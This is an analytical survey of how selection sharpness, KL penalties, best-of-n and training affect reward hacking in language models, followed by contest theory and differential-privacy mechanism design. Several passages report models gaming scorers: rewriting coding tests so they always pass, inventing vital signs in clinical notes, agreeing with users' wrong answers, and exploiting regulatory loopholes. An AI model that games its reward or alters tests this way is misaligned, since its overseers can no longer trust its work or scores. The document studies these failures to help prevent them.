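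In this idealized setting, stopping after t rounds at sharpness β gives the same result as training to completion with w = 1/(tβ). Either way, someone has to choose the penalty weight or the stopping point. The 1% exploit ends up at 2.7% of outputs with w = 1, 35.5% with w = 0.25, and 99.6% with w = 0.1.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case, in which bad outputs start with frequency ε and the scorer overrates them by γ points relative to good ones. Bad outputs reach half of all outputs when 1/w equals $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This threshold rises only logarithmically as bad outputs become rarer. For the same γ, an exploit that the model initially writes once in a million outputs has a threshold only about three times as high as one it writes once in a hundred.

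One example is a language model that answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer. The model had the relevant facts in its prompt and chose the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The penalized optimum at 1/w = 4, computed directly without training, had an error rate of 37.7%.

Mixing a fixed set of original outputs into the training data every round also restrains the model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model's scores still improve, in the sense that the average of $e^{s}$ stays above its initial value. Their equations also imply that the final share of the 1% exploit depends on sharpness. If half of each round's data comes from the starting model and the selector has a large pool, the exploit settles at 22.7% with β = 1 but at only 1.4% with β = 0.25. With the hard rule and sixteen drafts, it settles at 50.5%.

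This happens because each round of selection multiplies a rare exploit's share by $e^\beta$, and mixing then halves the result. At β = 0.25 the combined multiplier is 0.64, so the exploit cannot spread far. At β = 1 it is 1.36, so the exploit grows until it is common enough that selection boosts it much less. Soft selection therefore protects against the exploit when something pulls the model back, and otherwise only delays it. It would also keep a rare but excellent output rare, because the same arithmetic applies.

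Like the limits on one-shot selection, these methods protect only against flaws that are uncommon in the starting model. Wahi uses the five outputs to compare three ways of optimizing against a score: changing the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Restricting the set of prompts limits how far the model can move. When the overrated outputs were rare, quality under this restriction ended at a respectable 0.60. When the scorer instead overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the same restricted prompts lowered quality to 0.04. Changing the weights and selecting among outputs also lowered quality from the start.

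A more direct remedy is to correct the scorer before training. Experts who label ordinary outputs rarely see the exploit, so Dandapanthula and colleagues choose outputs to label from those that a model trained on the flawed score would write, with extra weight on the less likely ones. They tested this on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The scorer gave higher scores to notes that recorded vital signs, so inventing them raised the score.

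Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes and then trained the model. The share rose to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model and fell to 1.0% when they came from the more suspicious selection. In the first case, a fault about as rare as the 1% exploit grew twelvefold in actual training. Another language model provided the labels, so a physician might have flagged different notes.

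### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and those parameters affect its answers to every prompt. Reinforcement learning, for instance, makes outputs that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. Rewarding a trick on one prompt can therefore change how often the model uses it on other prompts.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 problems, an automatic checker accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. Both earned the same reward, so the formula predicts that training will leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged at any sharpness. A softer rule would only let through more answers that the checker rejects.

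Training changed the share of wrong answers among those the checker accepted, and the direction depended on how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, the share was 12.8%. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut the share to 2.5%, because each wrong answer earned a reward on one problem and a penalty on the other 63. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, with wide variation between runs. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. The pattern disappeared when each problem had a separate copy of the model.

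A penalty for moving away from the starting model can preserve that model's faults as well as its strengths. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a penalty weight of 0.3 pulled the model back to its original mix of right and wrong answers and lowered its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

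### Experiments on temperature and penalties

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much a KL penalty helps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. The researchers trained small models on school math problems, using a language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, it rose to 55.5% instead. In such runs, models fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and made-up formatting tags.

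The penalty helped most when the scorer was easiest to fool. It raised a smaller model's final accuracy only slightly, from 20.7% to 24.2%. When a rule-based checker replaced the judge, the penalty lowered that model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

Other studies found much less benefit:

- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that did not reason before scoring. It compared penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case.
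- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used the model's own confidence as the reward. A penalty weight of 0.005 slowed the deterioration but did not prevent it. Of the group sizes it tried, 8, 12 and 16 outputs per prompt, confidence rose fastest with 16.

Many of these penalties may have been too small for the scale of the scores, which could partly explain the weak results. According to the formula, if an exploit gains one point, a penalty weight of 0.1 allows a total pressure of 10, which is enough for the exploit to take over unless it starts out rarer than about one output in 22,000.

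Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the penalty's reference point to the current model several times during training worked better than any fixed weight they tried. The formula doesn't predict this, because in theory resets only weaken the penalty, making i rounds equivalent to one round with weight w/i. With resets, a stronger reward model preferred one summarization model's summaries to the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, up from 62.2%. They argue that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks of the score, where a small change to the model loses the reward, and that long training between resets moves the model to broader peaks. Penalizing narrow peaks directly gave 67.8% accuracy in the math experiment, against 55.5% for the KL penalty.

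Lowering the sampling temperature makes the pool of outputs less varied but, unlike changing β, leaves the selection rule the same. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) varied both temperature and the KL penalty. Their models wrote strategies for simulated institutions based on real regulations, and the researchers counted how many historically known loopholes the strategies rediscovered during training.

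| Setting during training | Share of known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 1.0, no penalty (default) | 0.70 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, five weights from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Lower temperatures reduced the discovery of loopholes, apparently by making the model explore less. But the scores are averages over three environments, each scored in steps of 0.1, so the whole drop from 0.70 to 0.57 amounts to four steps. The measure also counts whether the model ever found a loophole, not how often it used one. In the experiments that used confidence as the reward, training at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 gave similarly poor results.

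The closest thing to a test of sharpness is in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis. Its training method has a reward temperature, which works like 1/β. The paper reports that a sharper reward could improve performance but made reward hacking much more likely, with the model cutting its speech off early to gain reward. To counter this, the researchers started with a soft reward and sharpened it gradually. They also adjusted the learning rate, and they credit the two changes together.

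None of these experiments varied β while keeping the candidates, the training method and the amount of training fixed. Their results fit the idea that gentler optimization delays reward hacking, but they don't show whether softness has any benefit beyond the delay.

Softening the choice after training does little to reduce cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a model that had learned to pass a coding task by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The model cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most likely next word and in 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1, because by then it normally wrote the exploit.

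### Training a model for use under best-of-n

Drawing many outputs for every request takes a lot of compute. *BOND*, short for best-of-n distillation, avoids this by training a model so that a single output resembles the best of n from the original model. *Faster WIND* (2024) is a later attempt to reduce the compute this kind of training needs. Inference-aware fine-tuning, as in the InfAlign framework, instead trains a model to do well when a selector will still choose among its outputs.

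For best-of-n, the objective is then the expected score of the best output, and the scores of the others don't matter. This rewards variety in the scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of sixteen averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so training gains more from adding one point to the standard deviation than from adding one point to the mean. If the extra spread comes from the scorer's errors, quality gains nothing. (Contestants who compete for a single prize have a similar reason to take risks.)

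Best-of-n selection strengthens the training incentive most for rare exploits. Suppose training raises the share of drafts with an exploit from 1% to 5%. For a model that writes a single draft, the expected score rises by 0.04. Under best-of-16 it rises by 0.41, because the chance of at least one exploit in the pool goes from 14.9% to 56.0%. The pressure towards a very rare top-scoring output is n times as strong under best-of-n as with single drafts. With soft best-of-16 at β = 1, it is only about 2.5 times as strong, so a softer rule at the time of use also makes the training objective safer.

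The pressure to produce exploits weakens once they are fairly common. When a quarter of drafts contain one, the highest-scoring of sixteen contains one 99% of the time, so making exploits more common hardly raises the expected score. A developer who inspects individual drafts from such a model would find no exploit in three out of four, even though users almost never see those drafts.

Combining methods can also sharpen selection more than anyone intended. If a developer distils best-of-16 into a model and then runs best-of-16 on the result, users get the best of 256, and the 1% exploit appears in 92.4% of answers. Wahi describes a longer chain in which a prompt makes an exploit more common, selection amplifies it, and training on the selected outputs makes it permanent. Limiting each stage's KL divergence doesn't generally limit the KL divergence of the whole system, so the finished system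 needs its own test.

### Does a trained model have an incentive?

*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that reward in reinforcement learning usually shapes the model and is not something the model receives. The training program computes the reward after the model has acted and uses it to adjust the parameters. On this view, the common description of a model gaming its score to get reward is wrong. The essay compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, rather than to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting.

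One of its examples is an agent trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. This is to be expected if training merely kept whatever behaviour had reached the coin, because running to the right had worked as well as seeking the coin.

According to the essay, training might still favour a model with an internal goal closely related to the score, and such a model would try to score well, by deception if necessary. A commenter adds that developers could show a model its reward. So the disagreement is mainly about whether training produces score-seeking by default or only under some conditions.

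If selection alone shapes the model, β matters only through the multiplier $e^\beta$, and training can reinforce an exploit only after it appears in the samples. An exploit that the model writes once in a million drafts has about a 15% chance of appearing in 160,000 drafts. But a model that works out what the scorer rewards could produce the exploit on its first attempt. It could also change its behaviour as soon as it learned that the rule had changed, without further training.

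The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that current models can find many loopholes in scoring rules by reading them, without being trained on the reward. The prompts included the scoring rules and asked for a high-scoring strategy. Across 32 environments based on real regulations, sixty samples from the untrained model rediscovered 53.75% of the known loopholes, compared with 61.25% for reinforcement learning with the same number of samples. In environments set in invented worlds, the untrained model found more than reinforcement learning did, 60.6% against 52.1%.

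That doesn't show that the model tries to get a high score when nobody asks for one. A more informative test would give the same model the same task but tell it, in different runs, that the selector uses a hard rule, a soft rule or a lottery. If the rate of exploits changes with the announced rule, the proposer is acting strategically, and the value of an extra point under each rule matters.

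## How much is a gamed score worth to a strategic proposer?

A strategic proposer games the score when the extra chance of selection is worth more than what the proposer gives up to get it. A softer rule usually makes an extra point less valuable in a close contest, whether that point is honest or gamed. Softening can stop gaming altogether if the proposer has to give something up before gaining anything. If the proposer can game a little while giving up almost nothing, softening only reduces the amount of gaming.

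### What an extra point buys

Under the softmax rule, the selection chance $p_i$ of a candidate with score $s_i$ rises at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i} = \beta\, p_i (1 - p_i)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when the candidate has an even chance of winning and close to zero when it is almost certain to win or lose. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of three drafts that score 2, 1 and 0. Each entry is the rate at which a small increase in a draft's score raises its chance of winning, in percentage points per point of score.

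| Sharpness | Draft scoring 2 | Draft scoring 1 | Draft scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| β = 1 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| β = 2 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| β = 4 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.1 |

Softening the rule from β = 4 to β = 2 makes a small increase in score more valuable for all three drafts. At β = 4 the top draft already wins 98% of the time, so small changes hardly matter. The outcome is less certain at β = 2, so the same increase changes a draft's chance of winning more. Softening reliably weakens the incentive to game the selector only when the candidates are close.

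### Two equal rivals

Suppose two proposers of equal quality compete for a prize worth $V$. Each can add $g$ points to its score by gaming, at a cost of $cg^2/2$, so each further point costs more than the last. If the rival adds $g'$ points, the proposer's expected payoff is

$$V\sigma(\beta(g - g')) - \frac{c g^2}{2}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which gives the softmax rule's choice between two candidates. (Tullock's contest model and Lazear and Rosen's connect effort to winning in other ways.)

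A proposer keeps gaming until the marginal gain, $V\beta p(1-p)$, equals the marginal cost, $cg$. If both do the same amount, each has an even chance, so $p(1-p) = 1/4$ and

$$g = \frac{\beta V}{4c}$$

With $V = c = 1$, this gives:

| Sharpness | Gaming by each | Cost to each | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| β = 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
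| β = 3 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The two proposers' gaming cancels out, and each still wins half the time. Both would be better off if neither gamed, but a proposer whose rival is honest gains by gaming a little.

With n equal rivals, each has a 1/n chance of being selected, and the formula becomes $g = \beta V(n-1)/(n^2 c)$. At β = 1, each rival games by 0.25 points when there are two rivals and by 0.09 points when there are ten. Their combined gaming rises from 0.5 points to 0.9.

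This equilibrium fails when β reaches about 3.9, because above that a proposer's best alternative has a higher payoff. At β = 4, for example, each of the two rivals would game by one point at a cost of 0.5, which equals its expected winnings. A proposer would do better to cut its gaming to about 0.1 points and accept a less than 3% chance of winning. For other prizes and costs, the equilibrium fails when $\beta\sqrt{V/c}$ reaches about 3.9.

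Beyond this limit, there is no equilibrium in which each proposer chooses a fixed amount. The product $p(1-p)$ is the same for both rivals, so both would have to choose the same amount, and the only candidate is the amount just ruled out. The proposers have to randomize instead.

The Hirshleifer contest is a close relative of this model in which each unit of effort reduces a player's payoff by the same amount. In *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun (2018) prove that the game between two identical rivals has exactly one equilibrium, in which each rival chooses from a finite set of effort levels that always includes zero. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, they find that players choose fixed amounts of effort when selection is fairly noisy, while some or all of them randomize when there is little noise. A very sharp rule can therefore produce heavy gaming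 from some proposers and none from others, and the selector can't predict which.

### Softening cuts honest effort too

Now let each proposer also improve its work. Honest effort adds $q$ points at a cost of $aq^2/2$, and the score rises by $q + g$. An extra point raises the chance of selection equally whether it is honest or gamed, so the proposer sets both marginal costs equal to the same marginal gain:

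$$q = \frac{\beta V}{4a}, \qquad g = \frac{\beta V}{4c}, \qquad \frac{g}{q} = \frac{a}{c}$$

β has dropped out of the ratio. If honest points cost twice as much as gamed ones, with $a = 2$, $c = 1$ and $V = 1$, each proposer adds 0.375 honest points and 0.75 gamed points at β = 3. At β = 1, it adds 0.125 and 0.25. Two-thirds of the added score comes from gaming either way. (With two sources of points, this equilibrium holds up to a β of about 3.2.)

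This makes softening a poor remedy in this version of the model. Suppose each gamed point lowers quality by $d$, as padding might make an answer harder to use. Net quality is then

$$q - dg = \frac{\beta V}{4}\left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{d}{c}\right)$$

If the bracket is positive, a sharper rule improves quality, at least until the equilibrium breaks down. If it is negative, a pure lottery is best. Intermediate sharpness is never best. Making gaming harder works better, since doubling $c$ halves gaming and leaves honest effort unchanged.

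The constant ratio depends on both costs rising with the square of the points added. If the cost of gaming rises with the cube instead, gaming is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta}$. Cutting β to a quarter then cuts honest effort by three-quarters but gaming only by half, so softening increases gaming's share of the total. If the cost of gaming rises with the power 1.5, gaming is proportional to β², and the same cut reduces it to a sixteenth. To predict how softening changes the mix, a selector would need to know how quickly the marginal cost of each kind of point rises, which is hard to observe.

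### When gaming has a fixed cost

Some gaming is all or nothing. An applicant may have to pay a consultant who knows what reviewers reward, or risk a ban for fabricating a result. Suppose gaming costs a fixed amount $F$ and adds a fixed $\Delta$ points. For two equal rivals, it pays only if

$$V\left(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) > F$$

Gaming is worthwhile under the same condition whether or not the rival games, because a proposer gains as much by catching up with a gaming rival as by moving ahead of an honest one.

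With $V = \Delta = 1$ and $F = 0.2$, gaming pays only if it raises the chance of winning from 50% to more than 70%. That happens when β exceeds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The threshold rises with the fixed cost:

| Fixed cost F | Gaming pays when β exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 or more | never |

Below the threshold, a softer rule removes gaming and keeps some honest effort. With $a = 2$, honest effort is β/8, so it falls from 0.375 at β = 3 to about 0.11 just below the threshold for $F = 0.2$. This loss of about 0.27 points of honest improvement is worthwhile only if gaming lowers quality by more than that. With $F = 0.4$, the threshold is 2.20 and the selector keeps almost three-quarters of the honest effort. Softening is most useful when gaming is already difficult, and it does little when gaming is very easy. If $F = 0$,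 gaming benefits the proposer at every β above zero, although the gain becomes tiny as β approaches zero.

A constant cost per gamed point also produces a threshold. If each point costs $k$, the first point is worth at most βV/4, so nobody in this contest games while β is below 4k/V. The threshold exists because, at low β, even a small amount of gaming costs more than it gains. Under the quadratic cost, the first small amount costs almost nothing, so proposers always do some gaming.

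The thresholds also assume that the rivals start with equal scores. If a proposer starts two points behind an honest rival and can gain one point at a fixed cost of 0.1, it would still lose under a very sharp rule, so gaming is pointless. Gaming is worthwhile when β is between about 0.45 and 2.0. Softening the rule from β = 3 to β = 1 would therefore give this proposer a reason to game.

### Adding a uniform lottery

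A selector can also soften a rule by replacing it with a uniform lottery some fraction $m$ of the time. If the original rule gives a proposer a chance $p$ among n candidates, the mixed rule gives

$$p' = (1-m)p + \frac{m}{n}$$

The lottery term doesn't depend on the score, so mixing in a lottery with weight $m$ multiplies every gain from gaming by $1-m$. With a 30% lottery, gaming that would have raised the chance of selection by ten percentage points raises it by seven. If gaming has no downside for the proposer, the lottery doesn't change how much gaming is best for them.

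If gaming has a cost, deciding by lottery some of the time has the same effect as reducing the prize. In the quadratic model, a lottery that decides with probability $m$ multiplies both gaming and honest effort by $1-m$. Suppose instead that gaming has a fixed cost of 0.2 and the prize is 1. If the selector always takes the top score, a tied proposer gains 0.5 from gaming, before subtracting the cost. A lottery would have to decide at least 60% of the time to remove that incentive.

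No rule based only on the difference between two scores can avoid this trade-off. To deter a tied proposer from giving up 0.2 to gain a one-point lead by gaming, the rule must give a one-point lead at most a 70% chance of winning. The same limit then applies to a candidate who earns a one-point lead honestly. If the proposer gives up nothing by gaming, the limit is 50%.

The rules differ in how they treat other leads. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a piecewise linear rule that never picks a candidate more than a chosen distance δ below the top. With two candidates, the leader's chance of being picked rises in a straight line from 50% at a tie to 100% at a lead of δ. The table compares three rules that each give a candidate with a one-point lead a 70% chance.

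| Rule | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Largest gain from one gamed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top pick 40% of the time, lottery 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40 points |
| Softmax, β = 0.85 | 60% | 70% | 84% | 93% | 21 points |
| Piecewise linear, δ = 2.5 | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 20 points |

The last column covers every possible starting position. Under the rule with the lottery, a proposer half a point behind can raise its chance of selection from 30% to 70% by gaming one point, because the chance jumps when it overtakes its rival. The other two rules have no such jump. The piecewise linear rule is also more reliable at picking a candidate that is much better than its rival. Mixing in a uniform lottery is easy to explain, but it is the worst of the three in this comparison.

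### How smooth can a good rule be?

Epasto and colleagues study how quickly a rule's selection probabilities must change with scores to keep its picks close to the top score. They call a rule δ-approximate if the expected score of its pick is never more than δ below the top score. Softmax achieves this with n candidates when β = ln(n)/δ. If δ is half a point, β is 1.4 for two candidates, 5.5 for sixteen and 8.3 for sixty-four. A selector who adds candidates may therefore have to sharpen the rule to keep the same guarantee.

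An argument from one of their proofs shows why some incentive to game is unavoidable. Suppose sixteen candidates are tied and the rule treats them alike, so each has a 6.25% chance of winning. One of them then gains a point. If that candidate now wins with probability $p$, the pick's expected score is $1-p$ points below the top score. A rule that guarantees a shortfall of at most half a point must therefore give the new leader at least a 50% chance. The extra point raises its chance at least eightfold, whatever formula the rule uses.

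Which rule is best depends on how the selector measures smoothness. If the measure is the ratio between an option's old and new probabilities, no δ-approximate rule can improve on softmax by more than a constant factor. Any rule that is smooth by this measure must also give very bad options some chance, because raising an excluded option's probability above zero makes the ratio infinite. If the measure is the difference between the old and new probabilities, the piecewise linear rule can be smoother than softmax by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options. The difference is the relevant measure for a proposer deciding whether to game, because it determines the expected prize.

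### Why a small gain from lying doesn't make honesty best

Sometimes the people who send in reports are not the candidates. For instance, a committee member who favours one of ten projects might give the others dishonestly low ratings. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, showed that a softmax rule limits the gain from such lies. Their version, the exponential mechanism, applies the softmax rule to the possible outcomes, each with a score based on everybody's reports.

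Suppose that changing one report can change the score of any outcome by at most $S$. The weight of an outcome then changes by at most a factor of $e^{\beta S}$. The sum of all the weights, by which the rule divides, also changes by at most $e^{\beta S}$. So one report can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of

$$e^{2\beta S}$$

This property is called differential privacy because it also limits what the result reveals about any one person's report. Avigad (2008) explains in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, that a person whose payoff lies between 0 and 1 can gain at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ by lying, where $\varepsilon = 2\beta S$. Some online learning rules for choosing among forecasters are approximately truthful in a similar way.

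The bound is useful when many people share influence over the outcome. Suppose the committee has 1,000 members, each member rates projects from 0 to 1, and a project's score is its average rating. One member can change a score by at most 0.001. With β = 50, a lie can change a project's chance by at most 10.5%, and the expected score of the chosen project is within 0.05 of the best. With ten members, the bound would be a factor of about 22,000, too large to be useful. The bound is also weak for a proposer who controls its own score. In the model of two rivals, with β = 3 and one point to gain, the bound is a factor of 403, although a proposer who starts with an even chance can at most double it.

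Under a strong bound, a person gains little by switching from one report to another, including from a lie to the truth. The bound therefore does not make honest reporting the best strategy. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, describe this as a drawback of the approach, because every report is then about as good as any other.

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, give an example in which lying is always slightly better. A seller of a digital product must charge everyone either 0.5 or 1. Buyers report what the product is worth to them, and the exponential mechanism is more likely to choose the price that would bring in more revenue. A buyer who values the product at more than 1 gains by reporting a lower value, because this makes the low price more likely.

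Suppose there are 100 such buyers, the score is revenue per buyer, and β = 20. When everyone else is honest, one lie raises the chance of the low price from about 0.0045% to 0.0055%. The gain is negligible, but the liar loses nothing. If all 100 buyers reason this way, the seller charges the low price almost every time and loses half the revenue. The guarantee for individuals doesn't prevent this, because a group of $t$ people can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{t\varepsilon}$, which here is $e^{40}$.

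Payments can make honesty exactly optimal. In *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, Huang and Kannan (2012) consider a selector who wants to maximize the total value of the outcome to the participants. They charge each participant according to how that participant's report affects everyone else. After the charge, each participant's expected payoff rises and falls with the same quantity that the softmax rule maximizes, which is expected total value plus a bonus for randomness, so nobody can gain by distorting the calculation. The payments do this at every positive β, so honesty does not depend on the softness of the rule, which provides privacy. In the limit of a hard rule, the payments become the standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, a classic way to reward truthful bidding.

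Nissim and colleagues get honest reports without payments by combining the exponential mechanism with a different kind of lottery. The seller usually uses the exponential mechanism, but occasionally picks a price at random and holds each buyer to the decision that would be best if the buyer's report were true. A buyer who values the product at 1.25 but reports 0.75 can't buy when the random price is 1, and so misses a gain of 0.25. With 10,000 buyers and β = 10, their theorem implies that using the random price 3.2% of the time is enough to make honesty strictly best. This works because the lottery penalizes lying, which a uniform lottery over candidates doesn't do.

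Their argument also depends on the softness. In another of their examples, the seller nearly always charges the price that would bring in the most revenue, and one high report is enough to trigger a high price. If everyone else reports a low value, a buyer with a high value would lose almost all the benefit of the low price by reporting honestly, and a small chance of being held to a false report is too weak to deter lying. Under the exponential mechanism with many buyers, one report affects the price so little that a small penalty outweighs the gain from lying.

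## What does contest theory say about effort, cheating and risk?

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how luck in choosing a winner changes what contestants do. In their standard models, more luck usually reduces both honest effort and gaming. But it can reduce sabotage, detectable cheating and gambling more than honest effort. A rule with no luck also does not always produce the most effort.

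### The two standard models

In the model of the economist Gordon Tullock, each of n proposers chooses an effort $x_i$, pays for it whether or not it wins, and wins a prize worth $V$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}$$

The number $r$ sets how strongly effort affects the outcome. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) describes this formula and its generalizations as by far the most popular for contests with a limited number of players.

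If effort costs one unit per unit, a proposer keeps adding effort until the marginal gain, $rVp(1-p)/x$, equals 1. Equal proposers each win with probability 1/n, so

$$x = \frac{r(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

This formula has the same form as the earlier result for n equal rivals under softmax, with r in place of β. It holds only while r is at most n/(n−1), which is 2 for two proposers. At that limit, the proposers' combined effort equals the value of the prize, and beyond it each would do better to drop out than to follow the formula.

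Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled promotions instead. Each of two workers produces an output equal to effort plus luck, and the higher output earns $W_1$ while the lower earns $W_2$. An extra unit of effort changes the result only if the two would otherwise have been almost tied. In equilibrium, therefore,

$$C'(x) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

where $C'(x)$ is the marginal cost of effort and $g(0)$ is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for each worker, $g(0)$ is 0.28. Doubling the standard deviation halves it to 0.14. Here too the equilibrium exists only if there is enough luck.

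The incentive to exert effort depends on the prize gap multiplied by the density, so a firm can offset more luck with a bigger gap. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills haven't suddenly tripled. The prospect of the raise motivates everyone below. By the same formula, a selector who softens a rule and then raises the prize to restore effort would also restore the incentive to game the score.

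Noise with a higher variance does not always lower effort. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two kinds of noise between −1 and 1, one concentrated near zero and the other near the two ends. The second has three times the variance, but both produce the same effort in contests with two or three contestants. With four or more, the noise with the lower variance produces less effort. Noise reliably lowers effort when it spreads every pair of percentiles further apart. Lowering β does this because it stretches the whole distribution.

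### Why softmax is the same as adding noise

Suppose a selector adds independent random noise to each score and takes the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is $\exp(-e^{-\beta\varepsilon})$, this procedure is exactly the softmax rule with sharpness β.

The proof has two steps. The highest of several scores with Gumbel noise is itself a score with Gumbel noise, centred on $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}$. So candidate $i$ faces, in effect, a single rival with that score. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so candidate $i$ wins with probability

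$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{\beta s_j}/e^{\beta s_i}} = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β points. When β = 1 and this noise is added to the scores of the three drafts (2, 1 and 0), the first draft has the highest total 66.5% of the time, the same as under softmax.

A selector who always takes the top score may therefore already be using a soft rule. If reviewers' errors are random and proposers can't predict them, each proposer faces the same odds as under softmax.

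The equivalence also connects the two models. The logistic density at zero is β/4, and substituting this into Lazear and Rosen's formula gives the earlier result that two equal rivals each have a marginal cost of βV/4. If the score is the logarithm of effort, softmax becomes Tullock's formula with r = β. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) use this link to apply their results for one model to the other.

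### What happens with no noise

As the noise disappears, Tullock's contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and the losers don't get their effort back. No fixed level of effort is stable. If one of two proposers always puts in effort worth 0.6 for a prize worth 1, the other can win with 0.61. If the first puts in 1, the other does better to put in nothing, and then the first could have won with far less.

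In equilibrium, each of two equal proposers picks an effort at random, with every amount between 0 and V equally likely. An effort of $x$ wins with probability $x/V$, so the expected prize is $x$ and the expected profit is zero at every amount. Average effort is V/2, as in Tullock's formula at r = 2. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) explains that with n equal proposers, expected profit is also zero and each one's expected cost is V/n.

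### Why sharper selection can lower effort

Morgan and colleagues prove that with equal proposers and rising marginal costs, total effort is highest at an intermediate level of noise, the lowest at which every proposer still chooses a fixed effort. In a Tullock contest where cost is proportional to $x^\gamma$, this level corresponds to $r = \gamma n/(n-1)$.

For two proposers with a prize of 1 and a cost of $x^2/2$, this gives r = 4:

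| Sharpness | Average effort | Average effort of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| r = 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| r = 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| r = ∞ | 0.94 | 1.13 |

Expected profit is zero both at r = 4 and under the hard rule, so each proposer's expected cost is 0.5 in both cases. Under the hard rule, effort varies at random. When marginal cost rises with effort, varied effort costs more than steady effort with the same average, so the same expected cost produces less effort on average under the hard rule. If marginal cost were constant, average effort would be the same at every sharpness above the limit.

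The last column matters more to a selector who uses only the winning candidate. The hard rule lowers average effort by 6% in this example but raises the winner's by 13%, because it selects whichever proposer worked harder. Similarly, in Morgan and colleagues' model of large contests, perfect accuracy is always best for an organizer who cares only about the winners' output. Their case against sharp selection therefore applies much more to employers, who benefit from everybody's work, than to someone choosing one draft or design. But if the extra points come from gaming, the increase in the winner's effort is harmful, because the hard rule selects whoever gamed the most.

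Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of sharpness. Their selector ranks contestants perfectly, and they vary how unequal the prizes are, how large the contest is and how many people enter. When marginal costs rise with effort, making a contest more competitive in any of these ways discourages effort. For example, if three contestants with a cost of $x^2/2$ compete for a single prize of 1, average effort is 0.71. If the top two get 0.5 each, it rises to 0.79. A single large prize makes very high effort worthwhile but lowers the return on moderate effort, so effort varies more, which raises its average cost.

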